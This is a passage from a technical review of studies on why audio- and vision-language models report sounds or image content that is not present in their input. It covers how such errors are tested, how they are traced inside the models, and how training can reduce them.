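If a model bases its answer on the right sound, $M$ should be higher for every version that contains the sound than for the version without it. To check this, the method subtracts $M$ for the version without the sound from the lowest $M$ among the versions with it, and counts a result of zero or less as a failure.

Given a mixture of a creaking door and footsteps, Qwen3-Omni correctly answered that a door creaked, with $M = 3.63$. Removing the door lowered $M$ to 2.87, and removing the footsteps lowered it to 0.88. The result is 0.88 − 2.87 = −1.99, so the model was more confident about the door when the audio contained only footsteps than when it contained only the door. A test that checked only whether $M$ fell when the door was removed would have counted this as a pass.

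Across eight models, 6.3% of 18,911 correct answers failed in this way. Checking only whether confidence fell after removing the sound in question would have missed 42.5% of the failures. The failure rate rose from 4.9% when that sound was 5 decibels louder than the others to 8.4% when it was 5 decibels quieter, so a good test should include quiet sounds.

The paper's more relevant figure for invented evidence is that, after the researchers removed the sound, the models still preferred "present" in 27.3% of the cases they had originally answered correctly. In most of these, the model was less confident than when the sound was there, so a stricter cut-off for that mixture could have given the right answers. But a user who sees only the answers would still read that the removed sound was present.

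Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built ten-second scenes from separate sound effects and asked whether sounds were present, how often they occurred and in what order. They changed the scenes in ways that should alter the answer, such as removing a sound or reversing the order, and in ways that shouldn't, such as changing the background.

All five models responded correctly to fewer than half of the changes that should have altered the answer, from 22.8% for Audio Flamingo Next to 45.9% for Qwen3-Omni. But Audio Flamingo Next lost the least accuracy when the changes shouldn't have mattered, so a test with only harmless changes would have made the least responsive model look the most robust.

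Morais and colleagues also estimated which parts of each clip supported the answer by silencing half-second windows in different combinations and measuring how the model's preference shifted. They call an answer grounded if the relevant sound had more influence per second than the clip as a whole. Between 66.6% and 72.5% of wrong answers were grounded in this sense, which suggests that models often locate the right sound but misinterpret it.

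However, the paper's figures for all answers, right and wrong, are about the same, from 69.1% to 73.1%, so being grounded in this sense is a weak sign that an answer is correct. The estimates are also too noisy to judge individual answers, so Morais and colleagues draw conclusions only from averages over thousands of items.

### Grading the trace

The methods so far require several runs for every question. Li and colleagues propose ARIA-Rubrics, which grades a single trace automatically. A prompt divides the trace into perception, analysis, reasoning and answer, and the final score is the average of six measures:

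- how well the sounds listed under perception match the recording, according to a model that compares audio with text
- how similar in meaning each part is to the one before
- how specific and informative each part is
- whether each part makes the correct answer easier to predict
- whether each part logically supports the next
- how much audio vocabulary the trace contains.

Only the first of these compares the trace with the recording, so a consistent, detailed trace about an invented sound can do well on the other five.

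Human annotators' ratings support this. On a scale from −1 to 1, their correlation with the match to the recording was 0.563, but with audio vocabulary it was only 0.070. With the combined score it was 0.671. A model called AudSemThinker scored high on vocabulary partly because it repeated lists of sounds. This strengthens the objection to StepFun's filter, since audio vocabulary alone barely predicts the quality of a trace.

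The correlations probably compare averages for whole models, because most of the reported significance levels fit 18 data points, one for each of nine models on each of two benchmarks. A measure that ranks models well may still fail to identify an individual bad trace. The paper also gives two different sizes for the human study, 45 annotators in one place and nine in another.

The score for matching the recording may also be unstable. Qwen2.5-Omni scored highest of the nine models on one benchmark (0.434) and lowest on the other (0.193), which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that every measure ranks the models consistently across benchmarks.

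One printed example shows how the combined score can mislead. Asked where a speaker with an Indian accent might come from, Qwen2.5-Omni wrote that the speech had no regional accent and answered "United States". The statement about the accent falsely describes the recording, and the rest of the reasoning depends on it. Li and colleagues still rate this trace highly and blame the wrong answer on a lack of knowledge about Indian English.

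Grading each claim separately would catch that error. The tester splits the trace into statements about the recording, and someone who has listened to it marks each one true, false or impossible to tell. Conclusions need a separate mark, because a sensible conclusion can rest on a false observation.

A practical test combines this with removing one sound. Suppose a kettle whistles twice and a door slams in the kitchen recording, but a model's trace also mentions a running tap. The tester makes a second version without the kettle and asks the model a neutral question about each version, such as "What is happening in this recording?"

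| Claim in the trace | Original recording | Kettle removed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kettle whistles | Claimed | Not claimed | The claim depends on the sound |
| A door slams | Claimed | Claimed | Correct both times |
| A tap is running | Claimed | Claimed | Invented both times |

If the model still reports the kettle after its sound has been removed, its correct claim about the first version was probably a guess based on what kitchens usually sound like. If it stops mentioning the door, removing the kettle has affected more than it should, and the tester should listen for damage to the recording. Mixing the test clips from separate recordings avoids this damage, because the tester can leave out one sound without changing the others.

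The tester should run the model several times on each version and compare how often each claim appears. If a kettle appears in nine of ten traces from the original and none from the edited version, that is good evidence that the claim depends on the sound. If it appears in five of ten and then four of ten, the test hasn't shown that the whistle made any difference.

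## Finding the cause in the training and inside the model

A model that describes speech in a silent clip may have learned in training that it can usually answer without using the audio. Or it may process the audio correctly but base its answer on something else, such as the picture or a caption. Both explanations can be true of the same model. The argument for the first is mainly mathematical, while researchers have tested the second by reading and altering the internals of open models.

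### What it costs to ignore the input

During training, a model assigns a probability to the correct answer for each example, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A confident right answer costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. For a question $Q$, a picture $V$ and an answer $A$, the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_\theta(A \mid Q, V)\right]$$

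where $p_\theta$ stands for the model's probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues compare the lowest loss that two kinds of model can reach. A model that uses the picture does best when its probabilities match how often each answer is right for that question and picture. Its remaining loss is $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty about the answer that is left when both are known. A model that ignores the picture can only match how often each answer is right for the question, so its lowest loss is $H(A \mid Q)$. Ignoring the picture therefore costs

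$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the picture adds once the question is known. The same derivation works for recordings.

Suppose developers train a model to answer "Is anyone speaking?" and the answer is always clear from the recording. A model that uses the recording can reach zero loss, while one that ignores it does best by giving "yes" a probability equal to the share of clips with speech. The table shows the loss, in bits, for the model that ignores the recording.

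| Share of clips with speech | Loss on a clip with speech | Loss on a clip without speech | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

In the last two rows, most of the penalty comes from the few clips without speech. Collections such as GigaSpeech cut out parts without speech, and a model trained only on clips with speech would not be penalized for always answering yes.

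Ahmed and colleagues go further, claiming that more training on the same data can't separate the two kinds of model. That is strictly true only if the picture adds no information. At 90%, the model that uses the audio has a loss 0.47 bits lower, so ideal training would find that model. They argue that real training falls short because the language model is already good at text, so the text route lowers the loss first and leaves little error for the picture route to learn from. This is plausible given the order in which developers build these models, but the formula doesn't prove that training proceeds this way.

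In practice, having the picture raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points across the paper's ten subject areas, which range from radiographs to video frames. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the picture, although that figure includes lucky guesses. Ahmed and colleagues point out that neither number is an estimate of $I(A; V \mid Q)$.

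The training objective also can't be the only cause. Qwen2.5-VL models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters produced mirages for 45.0%, 38.6% and 28.1% of unsuitable pictures, even though they belong to one family. Larger models seem to learn something about unsuitable pictures that the loss argument doesn't predict.

### Inputs that training leaves out

Ahmed and colleagues' second result concerns inputs that never appear in the training data. Ordinary training examples pair each question with the picture it is about. The loss is an average over those examples, so it doesn't depend on what the model does when the picture is missing, blank or unrelated. Two models could have exactly the same loss even if one responds to a missing picture with a request for it and the other with an invented description.

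That much follows from the definition of the loss. To predict what a model will actually do, Ahmed and colleagues add an assumption, which they introduce with the word "Suppose". They assume that the model fills the gap by averaging over the pictures its training makes likely for that question:

$$P(a \mid q, \text{no picture}) = \sum_{v} w(v \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, v)$$

Here $a$ is an answer, the sum runs over possible pictures $v$, and the weight $w(v \mid q)$ is how likely each picture is given the question $q$. They then simplify further by replacing the average with the single most likely picture.

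If the assumption holds, it would explain why Gemini 3 Pro so often diagnosed diseases from medical images that nobody had sent. People publish and collect medical images because they show something noteworthy, so the likely picture for a question about a mole would be a suspicious mole, and the model would describe that. Gemini gave a range of diagnoses for the same request, which fits the average better than the single picture, because a single picture should produce much the same diagnosis each time.

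But medical writing also focuses on disease, so a model could get the same skew from text alone. A direct test would compare how often a model invents each diagnosis with how often that diagnosis appears in its training images and, separately, in its training text.

The formula averages over imagined pictures. By the rules of probability, this gives the same result as predicting the answer directly from the question, provided both methods reflect the same data. A model could therefore give all of these answers without forming anything like a picture, so the answers alone can't show whether it formed one.

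One experiment supports the claim about missing supervision. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on only ordinary examples, each with the right picture. Its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but its mirage rate on unsuitable pictures rose from 44.7% to 96.4%, which a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed.

The format of the training answers may explain much of the rise. Telling the original model to answer directly had a similar effect, and further training on short answers could teach the same habit. Adding blank pictures to the training data, with a refusal as the target answer, gave better evidence of how training affects mirages. It stopped mirages for blank pictures but left the rate at 91.6% for wrong pictures, so the model learned to decline only the kind of input it had been trained to decline.

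Missing supervision doesn't explain every case. Whisper's invented subtitle credits look more like the result of incorrect supervision, so a developer should check whether the training data contain silent clips and, if so, what text accompanies them.

### Reading a sound out of the hidden states

Researchers examine a finished model's hidden states to find out whether it has detected a particular sound, because the loss argument can't show this. A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state for every token, which is a long list of numbers that later layers use and revise. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

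Researchers can apply that last conversion early, to the hidden states of the audio tokens, and note which word scores highest. This is called the logit lens. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* used it on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and got words such as "drill", "engine" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese. Most of the meaningful words appeared only in the last five layers.

The study used 500 video clips. Half kept their own soundtrack, and the other half got one from a different clip, chosen to be as unrelated to the picture as possible. The model had to describe the picture and sound in each clip, and a judge model scored its description of the sound against human-written captions. On a sample of 200 captions, the judge's scores correlated well with human ratings (0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement).

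The model averaged 60% on clips with their own soundtrack but only 23% on mismatched ones. Yet the words read out of its hidden states scored 61.4%. Two other models showed a similar gap on mismatched clips.

| Model | Sound in the written description | Sound readable in the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 23% | 61.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 22.1% | 75.4% |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 34.1% | 59.9% |

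The two columns use different scales. The first score penalizes a description for invented sounds, while the second only measures how many of the real sounds appear among the words read out from the model. Each audio token produces a word in every layer, so some words could match by chance. The true gap may therefore be smaller than it looks. But the pictures gave little clue to these sounds, so much of what the researchers read out must have come from the recording.

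The logit lens can show that information about a sound is present inside the model, but the model may not be able to use that information. A further experiment is needed to test whether it can affect the answer.

### Blocking attention to the picture

Researchers can find out which information an answer depends on by blocking attention in certain layers, so that one group of tokens can't draw on another there, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If the answer changes, it depended on information that the first group was getting from the second in those layers.

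In the same study, the researchers kept the generated words from drawing on the video tokens, in nine neighbouring layers at a time, and asked the model to describe what it heard. For mismatched clips, blocking the video in the last layers improved the description of the sound by about half in relative terms, because the picture had been interfering. When they blocked the audio tokens instead, the description got up to 50% worse, so the model did use some of the sound. Blocking the video helped VideoLLaMA 2.1 a great deal and MiniCPM-o 2.6 less.

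According to the paper, the improvement brings Qwen2.5-Omni close to its level on matched clips. But a 50% rise from 23% would give only about 35%, well short of 60%. The starting point may have been higher, because the prompt differed from the one used for those figures. Even so, the picture may not be the only obstacle.

In clips with their own soundtrack, blocking the audio made the model's description of the sound only about 10% worse, so much of the 60% score came from guessing sounds from the picture. A developer who tested the model only on ordinary videos would have mistaken these guesses for hearing.

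The study traces this habit to training. It gave Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions to Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that takes pictures but no sound, and checked how well Qwen2.5-VL could predict each word. For words describing sounds, Qwen2.5-VL's first choice matched Qwen2.5-Omni's word 66% of the time, and its top three choices included that word 85% of the time. In one clip, a helicopter flew over a city while the soundtrack contained a crying baby and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni reported a "clear and distinct" helicopter, as Qwen2.5-VL would have predicted. It also correctly mentioned the child speaking, which Qwen2.5-VL did not predict.

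The test's design produces some of the overlap. Half of the clips had matching soundtracks, where the picture often predicts the sound. Qwen2.5-VL also received the words written so far, and the next word is easy to guess after "the sound of a" when a helicopter is on screen. A separate figure for the mismatched clips would be better evidence.

### Why attention weights don't show the cause

Attention weights are easier to collect than blocking results, and papers often present them as a sign of what a model relies on. In this study, 40% to 50% of the attention from the words being generated went to the audio tokens in the first few layers, and almost none did afterwards. Attention to the video rose to between 20% and 40% in later layers. From these figures, a reader could easily conclude that the sound no longer mattered in the later layers.

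The blocking experiment contradicts that. Cutting off the audio did the most damage in the final layers, where the average attention to it was close to zero. The prompts for the two measurements differed slightly, but a small weight can clearly carry important information. A large weight doesn't guarantee useful information, because it doesn't show what the hidden state contains or whether later layers use it. A token in the question can also pick up information about the sound in an early layer and pass it on later, and the weights between the answer and the audio would not show this.

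*Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) uses attention weights in a more limited way, to find the attention heads (the separate units that compute attention within a layer) whose share of attention to the audio best predicts a correct answer. This is still a correlation, but it gives researchers a short list of heads to intervene on.

### When text overrides a recording

Text can override a recording much as a picture can. *Beyond Text Following* asked five models each question about a recording twice, once with a false description and once without. The table gives percentages averaged over the models. An item counts as a switch if the model preferred the recording's answer to the text's without the description, but preferred the text's answer with it.

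| Task | Right without the text | Right with false text | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds | 85.0 | 18.2 | 69.3 |
| Vocal sounds | 75.9 | 14.4 | 73.1 |
| Emotion | 48.9 | 5.0 | 56.6 |
| Spoken sentences | 96.5 | 34.4 | 57.5 |

The figures in the last column should be compared with a chance level of about 50%. A model that got no information from the recording would still pick the recording's answer over one wrong alternative about half the time. If it also followed the text whenever there was any, it would count as switching on about half the items. The 56.6% for emotion is therefore weak evidence that the models recognised the emotion and then switched to the text's answer. The evidence is much stronger for spoken sentences, because the models got 96.5% of them right from the recording alone.

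The researchers then used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. They chose items that a model answered correctly without the text but incorrectly with it. Copying the hidden state of the last token before the answer restored the right answer in 81% of cases on average, and in 50% for emotion. Copying the hidden states of the audio tokens or the question never restored it.

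The design guarantees part of this result. A model computes the first word of its answer from the last token, so copying a late enough state there has to bring back the other answer. In the prompt that the paper prints, the recording comes before the false description. Tokens in these models can only draw on earlier ones, so the description couldn't have changed the states of the audio tokens, and copying identical states has no effect. With that order, any harm must arise after the model has processed the recording, which supports overriding more simply than the patching does.

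The paper also checked whether the right answer was still present inside the model when it followed the false text instead of the audio. For Qwen2-Audio on vocal sounds, a simple classifier could identify the right answer from the late hidden states about 89% of the time, both with and without the false text. But a classifier trained on one kind of run was right only 8.7% of the time on the other. The information was still there, but in a form the model no longer used to produce its answer.

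Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, looked for the parts of a model that make one input override the other. They paired spoken sentences with text that differed in one detail, such as "open stations" instead of "closed stations", and gave the model two answers to choose from. They then estimated how much each attention head and neuron affected the answer when the evidence was only text or only sound. They call the most influential components in each case the text circuit and the audio circuit. The circuits they used to explain the models contained about 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox.

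When the text and the recording conflicted over an adjective, switching off the text circuit at the text tokens in Qwen2-Audio raised the share of answers that followed the recording from 33% to 82%. When they conflicted over a number, doing the same in Ultravox raised the share from 18% to 95%. Switching off the audio circuit usually lowered the share, for example from 33% to 13% for adjectives in Qwen2-Audio.

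Cho and colleagues conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses the sound. Their results show that the models had registered what the speaker said, because otherwise they could hardly have chosen the right answer so often. Suppression is harder to establish, because with only two possible answers, removing the evidence for one will favour the other even if the text had outweighed the sound without weakening it.

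With both circuits switched off, Qwen2-Audio chose the recording's answer about half the time, as one would expect if it had no evidence left. Ultravox chose it only 35% to 44% of the time, so some of its preference for the text's answer came from other parts of the model.

In a further experiment, they copied the audio tokens' hidden states from late layers into earlier ones. This raised the share of answers that followed the recording from about 35% to 46%, averaged over both models and eight languages, which is more evidence that the late states hold useful information. Their target was 50%, an equal split between the two sources, but that is a poor target if the user has asked the model to answer from the recording. The study covers only what a speaker said, not emotion or other sounds.

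### Where the recording reaches the text

A recording can influence the answer only after information from it has reached the text tokens. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, traced when this happens in five models. They ran each model once with the real recording and once with silence of the same length. They then repeated the silent run, but copied in some of the hidden states from the run with the recording. The recovery rate measures how much of the right answer's probability comes back:

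$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{silent}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{silent}}}$$

Suppose a model gives "female" a probability of 0.9 with the recording and 0.5 with silence. If copying one layer's states from the recording run into the silent run raises the probability to 0.8, the recovery rate is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 75%.

The models differed considerably in when information about the sound reached the text tokens. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, copying the text tokens' states had almost no effect until about the last third of the layers, so the information arrived late. It arrived gradually in the two DeSTA models and early in Voxtral. A remedy that changes particular layers may therefore work on one model and fail on another.

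The effect was strongest at the last token before the answer, which Chen and colleagues call a bottleneck. This is partly to be expected, because the model computes its answer from that token. Less predictably, the words naming the options, such as "male, female", sometimes had their own effect in the middle layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that these words prompt the model to retrieve the relevant sound, and that a model may guess from text when this doesn't happen.

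They didn't test that suggestion on invented sounds. Their analysis left out every item that a model got wrong with the real recording, so it describes how models succeed. A tester could apply the same method to failures and check whether the effect at the option words is missing. Silence can also change a model's answers, so it is a less neutral baseline than they assume.

### Whether a model forms a false image

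Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for signs of mirages in the hidden states of two vision-language models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They reworded each question four times and labelled an answer as mirage-like if the model still gave it without the picture, or as valid if the model then said that it needed the picture. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the label from the hidden states of the run with the picture.

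A linear probe on the hidden states detected mirages with 72% to 75% accuracy on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, and 57% to 68% on two other benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the words of the answers did worse in every comparison, though sometimes by just a few points. The hidden states therefore seem to contain some sign of a mirage that the wording of the answer doesn't reveal.

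Probes that used the difference between the hidden states with and without the picture did far better, reaching up to 97.4% accuracy on VQA-RAD. But the label also comes from comparing those two runs. If the model's response without the picture is that it can't answer, the hidden states for the two responses will differ. These probes could be useful as detectors, but their accuracy is weak evidence about what happens inside a model that has the picture.

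Ben-Levi and colleagues call the two mechanisms they suspect "textual biases", where the model answers from the question alone, and "spurious images", where it answers from a false internal picture. To measure how much a question gives away, they define a Prior Harnessing Index:

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\varnothing)$$

Here $a^*$ is the correct answer and $Q_\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, "What is the answer?" A positive value means the question alone makes the correct answer more likely. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. Because the radiology questions in VQA-RAD contained so few clues to the answer, the researchers suspect that the model answered them from a spurious image.

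A simpler explanation is that the question itself points firmly to a wrong answer. The index measures only whether the question points to the correct one. If "Is there a fracture?" leads a model to say yes whatever the film shows, the index will be negative whenever the correct answer is no, even if the model has not invented an image. In another check, Ben-Levi and colleagues used a language model to sort the questions in the other two benchmarks by whether a person would need the picture. If this sorting separated the two kinds of mirage, training separate probes on each group should have helped, but it didn't.

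They describe their evidence as correlational, but patching could provide a causal test. If a model has formed a false image of a fracture, copying the hidden states that supposedly hold it into a run with an unrelated question should make the model report a fracture in that run too.

### Sounds that don't get through

Most of these experiments use sounds that models can identify easily when nothing competes with them. Models are much worse at recognizing how something is said. Luo and colleagues describe the LISTEN benchmark, on which many models scored close to chance when the words gave no clue to the speaker's tone. In such cases, information about tone may never reach the language model in a usable form.

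Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Side Neuron Identification and Amplification for Acoustic Perception in Large Audio-Language Models*, found the neurons in the audio encoder that responded more strongly to the real recording than to noise of the same length, and amplified them. They tested this on VoxParadox, which has 2,000 questions about properties such as pitch, age and emotion. In each clip, the voice has one property while the words suggest another.

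| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Followed the words before | Followed the words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 13.1% | 38.8% | 75.5% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7.6% | 29.0% | 76.9% | 48.1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 21.2% | 30.9% | 64.0% | 43.0% |

Amplifying neurons in the language model instead had almost no effect on these three models. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the encoder is the right place to intervene.

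Chance is about 27.5% on this benchmark, which makes the gains less impressive. All three models started below chance because they followed the misleading words, and two finished only slightly above it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from following the words less often rather than recognising the voice better. Kimi-Audio's accuracy on emotion fell from 83.5% to 18.0%. The experiment also doesn't rule out overriding, because a stronger signal from the encoder might be harder for the words to override.

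Training can achieve much more. Other researchers trained a version of Audio Flamingo 3 for such questions, with a modified connection between the encoder and the language model. It averaged 70.5%, and scored 98.5% on pitch. This type of model can therefore handle pitch, but the comparison can't show whether the encoder, the connection or the language model caused the original's failure.

Even without a conflict, a model may recognise something and then fail to use it. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that as more kinds of input were added, models could still identify what each one contained but answered questions about them less accurately. Having the models first write down what they perceived improved performance by 7.29% on average across seven models. In the ALME test, however, transcribing the recording first made a model more likely to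 follow a false transcript. Writing down what it perceives may help a model when the information is hard to use, but not when the prompt already contains a false version of it.

### How the two accounts fit together

These models answered 76.6% of the questions in *Beyond Text Following* correctly once the false text was gone, which they couldn't have done if they ignored the recordings. Training evidently taught them to use sound, so they don't fit the extreme case in the loss argument, a model whose answers never depend on the input.

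The models learned much less from training about what to do when sources disagree. Ahmed and colleagues' point about missing pictures also applies here. Captions in training data usually match the recording, so models learn little from the loss about which to follow when they differ. A model can then learn to process both and still favour the text, which gives the answer directly. The fine-tuning experiment with ALME fits this explanation, since Ultravox followed false transcripts about half as often after its language model was trained on such conflicts.

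For video, the relevant quantity is $I(A; S \mid Q, V)$, or how much the sound $S$ helps predict the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ and the picture $V$ are known. When dogs on screen nearly always bark, this quantity is close to zero for a question about barking, so the loss does little to train the model to use the soundtrack, even if its encoder represents the barking well. Balanced training data would have to include silent dogs and barking from off screen.

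### Locating the fault in one model

A tester with access to a model's weights can look for where information about a sound is lost. If the model should report a siren, for example, the tester collects clips with and without sirens and trains one probe on the encoder's output and another on the language model's hidden states. The tester then asks the model about the siren twice, first with the recording alone and then with a misleading caption or picture added.

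| Siren readable in the encoder's output | Siren readable in the language model | Right from the recording alone | Right with a misleading source | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | The encoder |
| Yes | No | No | No | The projector between encoder and language model |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | How the language model uses sound |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | How it resolves conflicts |

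The clips used for the probes should be as similar as possible apart from the siren. If all the siren clips also contain traffic, a probe may learn to detect traffic instead. The tester should train the probe on some clips and test it on others, then repeat this with shuffled labels to find out how well it does by chance. If the probe fails, the model may still have encoded the siren, because a simple classifier can miss information stored in a complicated form.

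If the probes succeed and the answer is still wrong, the tester can copy hidden states from a run that gave the right answer or block attention to the misleading source. If the answer then changes to "siren", the model could have used the sound. Without access to the weights, the tester can only ask the two questions. With those, the tester can identify the last row of the table but can't tell the first three apart.

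## Training a model to decline or to check its input

Developers can retrain a model to point out a missing, silent or unsuitable input instead of inventing content, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Published methods generally keep the question but change the picture or sound so that the expected answer becomes wrong, then train the model to say so. They also include ordinary examples so that the model doesn't learn to deny everything.

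Pairing the same question with several inputs during training penalizes a model for guessing from the text. Suppose a question appears four times in the training data, once with the right picture and three times with an unsuitable one, where the model should decline to answer. A model that checks the picture can reduce its loss to zero, while one that ignores it will average no less than 0.81 bits, which it reaches by giving the ordinary answer a probability of 25% and the refusal 75%.

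### Training on absent sounds

Seth and colleagues built AHA-Guard, a training set of 120,000 preference pairs, alongside AHA-Eval. For written questions, the recording stays unchanged and the question is about a sound it doesn't contain. The better answer rejects that sound and the worse one accepts it. AHA-Guard also includes questions about sounds that are in the recording, where the worse answer omits something audible or adds something invented.

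The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Omni accepted absent sounds before and after this training.

| Source of the false premise | Task | Absent sound | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | Explicit question | Random | 23.58% | 13.88% |
| Written question | Explicit question | Plausible | 28.32% | 33.16% |
| Written question | Implicit question | Random | 68.74% | 39.01% |
| Written question | Implicit question | Plausible | 79.19% | 40.24% |
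| Voice in the recording | Description | Random | 68.87% | 68.94% |
| Voice in the recording | Description | Plausible | 94.57% | 67.84% |
| Voice in the recording | Implicit question | Random | 59.59% | 40.62% |
| Voice in the recording | Implicit question | Plausible | 96.71% | 86.63% |

The training worked best on implicit written questions. For plausible sounds, the gap between implicit and explicit questions shrank from 51 points to 7, so the model's answer depended much less on the wording. Part of the gap closed because the error rate on explicit questions rose by almost five points. The model still accepted most plausible sounds that a voice in the recording had mentioned.

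Seth and colleagues conclude that AHA-Guard doesn't make the model reject too much, but they report no error rate for sounds that are present. Wrong acceptances rose on explicit questions, which is evidence that the model doesn't simply deny every sound. But it could still have learned to reject the premise of any implicit question, even when the premise is true, as when a user asks "How many times does the kettle whistle?" about a recording of a whistling kettle. The test questions also come from the same process as the training pairs, so the improvement may be smaller on questions that real users write.

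### Training on videos with the wrong sound

Videos need a different kind of training pair, because a model can often pick the better answer from the picture without using the soundtrack. *Don't Let the Video Speak* addresses this with audio-contrastive preference training. The researchers took 5,000 captioned clips, had GPT-5 split each caption into what is visible and what is audible, and gave clips the soundtracks of other clips. They then made two types of pair:

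- **One input, two answers.** The model gets a video with a swapped soundtrack and a request to describe the sound. The better answer describes the new soundtrack, and the worse one describes the picture.
- **One answer, two inputs.** The original caption counts as better with the original soundtrack and worse with the swapped one. A model that gives the caption the same probability in both cases pays a penalty.

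Both types fit the DPO loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid c^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid c^+)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid c^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid c^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the better and worse answers, $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the inputs that go with them, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss holds the model to its starting point. When the pair has one input, $c^+ = c^-$. When it has one answer, $y^+ = y^-$.

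The researchers mixed these pairs with pairs from an earlier method, OmniDPO, which adds noise to the sound or picture instead of replacing it. For their main model, Video-LLaMA2, they trained only the audio projector, which took about three hours on one GPU.

The trained model was tested on AVHBench, a set of yes/no questions about videos whose pictures can suggest sounds that aren't there. The published scores are consistent with equal numbers of questions about present and absent sounds. On that assumption, we can calculate how often each model reported an absent sound and how often it missed a present one.

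| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Absent sounds accepted before | Absent sounds accepted after | Real sounds denied before | Real sounds denied after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaMA2 | 74.0% | 79.9% | 41% | 23% | 12% | 17% |
| video-SALMONN-2 | 63.2% | 68.8% | 17% | 41% | 57% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 66.7% | 69.3% | 65% | 60% | 1% | 2% |

Video-LLaMA2 invented fewer sounds, as intended, but denied a few more real ones. The paper also reports that the method reduced invented sounds in the other two models, but the calculated rates don't support this for video-SALMONN-2. That model had been denying most real sounds. Its accuracy rose because it answered yes more often, including for more than twice as many absent sounds as before. Qwen2.5-Omni hardly changed.

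Captions give better evidence that Video-LLaMA2 learned to use the soundtrack, since a model can't write a good caption just by denying sounds. On clips with swapped sound, its score for matching reference captions of the audio rose from 13.1 to 30.6. One of these clips showed frogs, but its soundtrack had a woman speaking and a cat meowing. The trained model described the woman and the cat, while the models trained in other ways reported croaking.

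The researchers also fine-tuned Video-LLaMA2 directly on captions of clips with swapped sound, without preference pairs. Its accuracy stayed at 74.0% on sounds and fell from 77.2% to 64.3% on questions about what was visible, so adding clips with the wrong sound to the training data isn't enough on its own.

### Timing, silence and mismatched sound

Wen and colleagues used the edits from their THUD test to train Qwen3-Omni. They began with ordinary fine-tuning, then applied DPO to 10,000 preference pairs drawn from edited clips and general video questions. Some pairs had the same two answers for an original video and a copy with shifted sound, but the better answer for one was the worse answer for the other, so a model that always says "in sync" gets half of these pairs wrong.

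Accuracy on timing rose from 34.3% to 83.1%. Most of the gain came from the first round of fine-tuning, which raised it to 73.9%. On a separate timing test with different videos, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 56.4%. Scores on four general video benchmarks stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Learning to judge timing barely helped the model recognise silence or mismatched sound, which makes sense because every clip in the timing data has a soundtrack that belongs to the video. Wen and colleagues therefore added a few clips with muted or swapped soundtracks. For one muted clip, the better answer says the soundtrack is silent, while the worse one describes female vocals, rain and thunder.

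With the extra clips, the average gain over the original Qwen3-Omni was 28 points across timing, silence and mismatched sound. The abstract credits this gain to the 10,000-pair recipe, although it depends on the extra clips. If the average includes the 48.8-point gain in timing, then timing accounts for more than half of the combined gain, and the other two skills improved by an average of about 18 points. The paper shows separate scores for silence and mismatched sound only in charts, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't completed a full training study for these two skills.

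Their results also seem to favour preference training over ordinary fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned on a mixture of timing and general examples without DPO, accuracy on one general benchmark fell from 69.2% to 43.8%. But the fine-tuning changed all of the model's weights, while DPO changed only a small set of added ones, so the drop may have come from changing so many weights rather than from the lack of preference pairs.

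### Training on unsuitable pictures

For pictures, Ahmed and colleagues developed a recipe called TIDE. It pairs each of 3,000 questions with the right picture, a black picture, a wrong picture from the same field and a wrong picture from a different field, which makes 12,000 examples. The model learns to give the ordinary answer when the picture is right, and otherwise to write a fixed sentence saying that the picture is blank or doesn't show what the question is about. This stage uses ordinary fine-tuning on a small set of weights added to the language model, and takes about half an hour on one GPU for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

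An earlier stage trains the projector to match each question with the right one of five candidate pictures by raising that picture's similarity score relative to the others.

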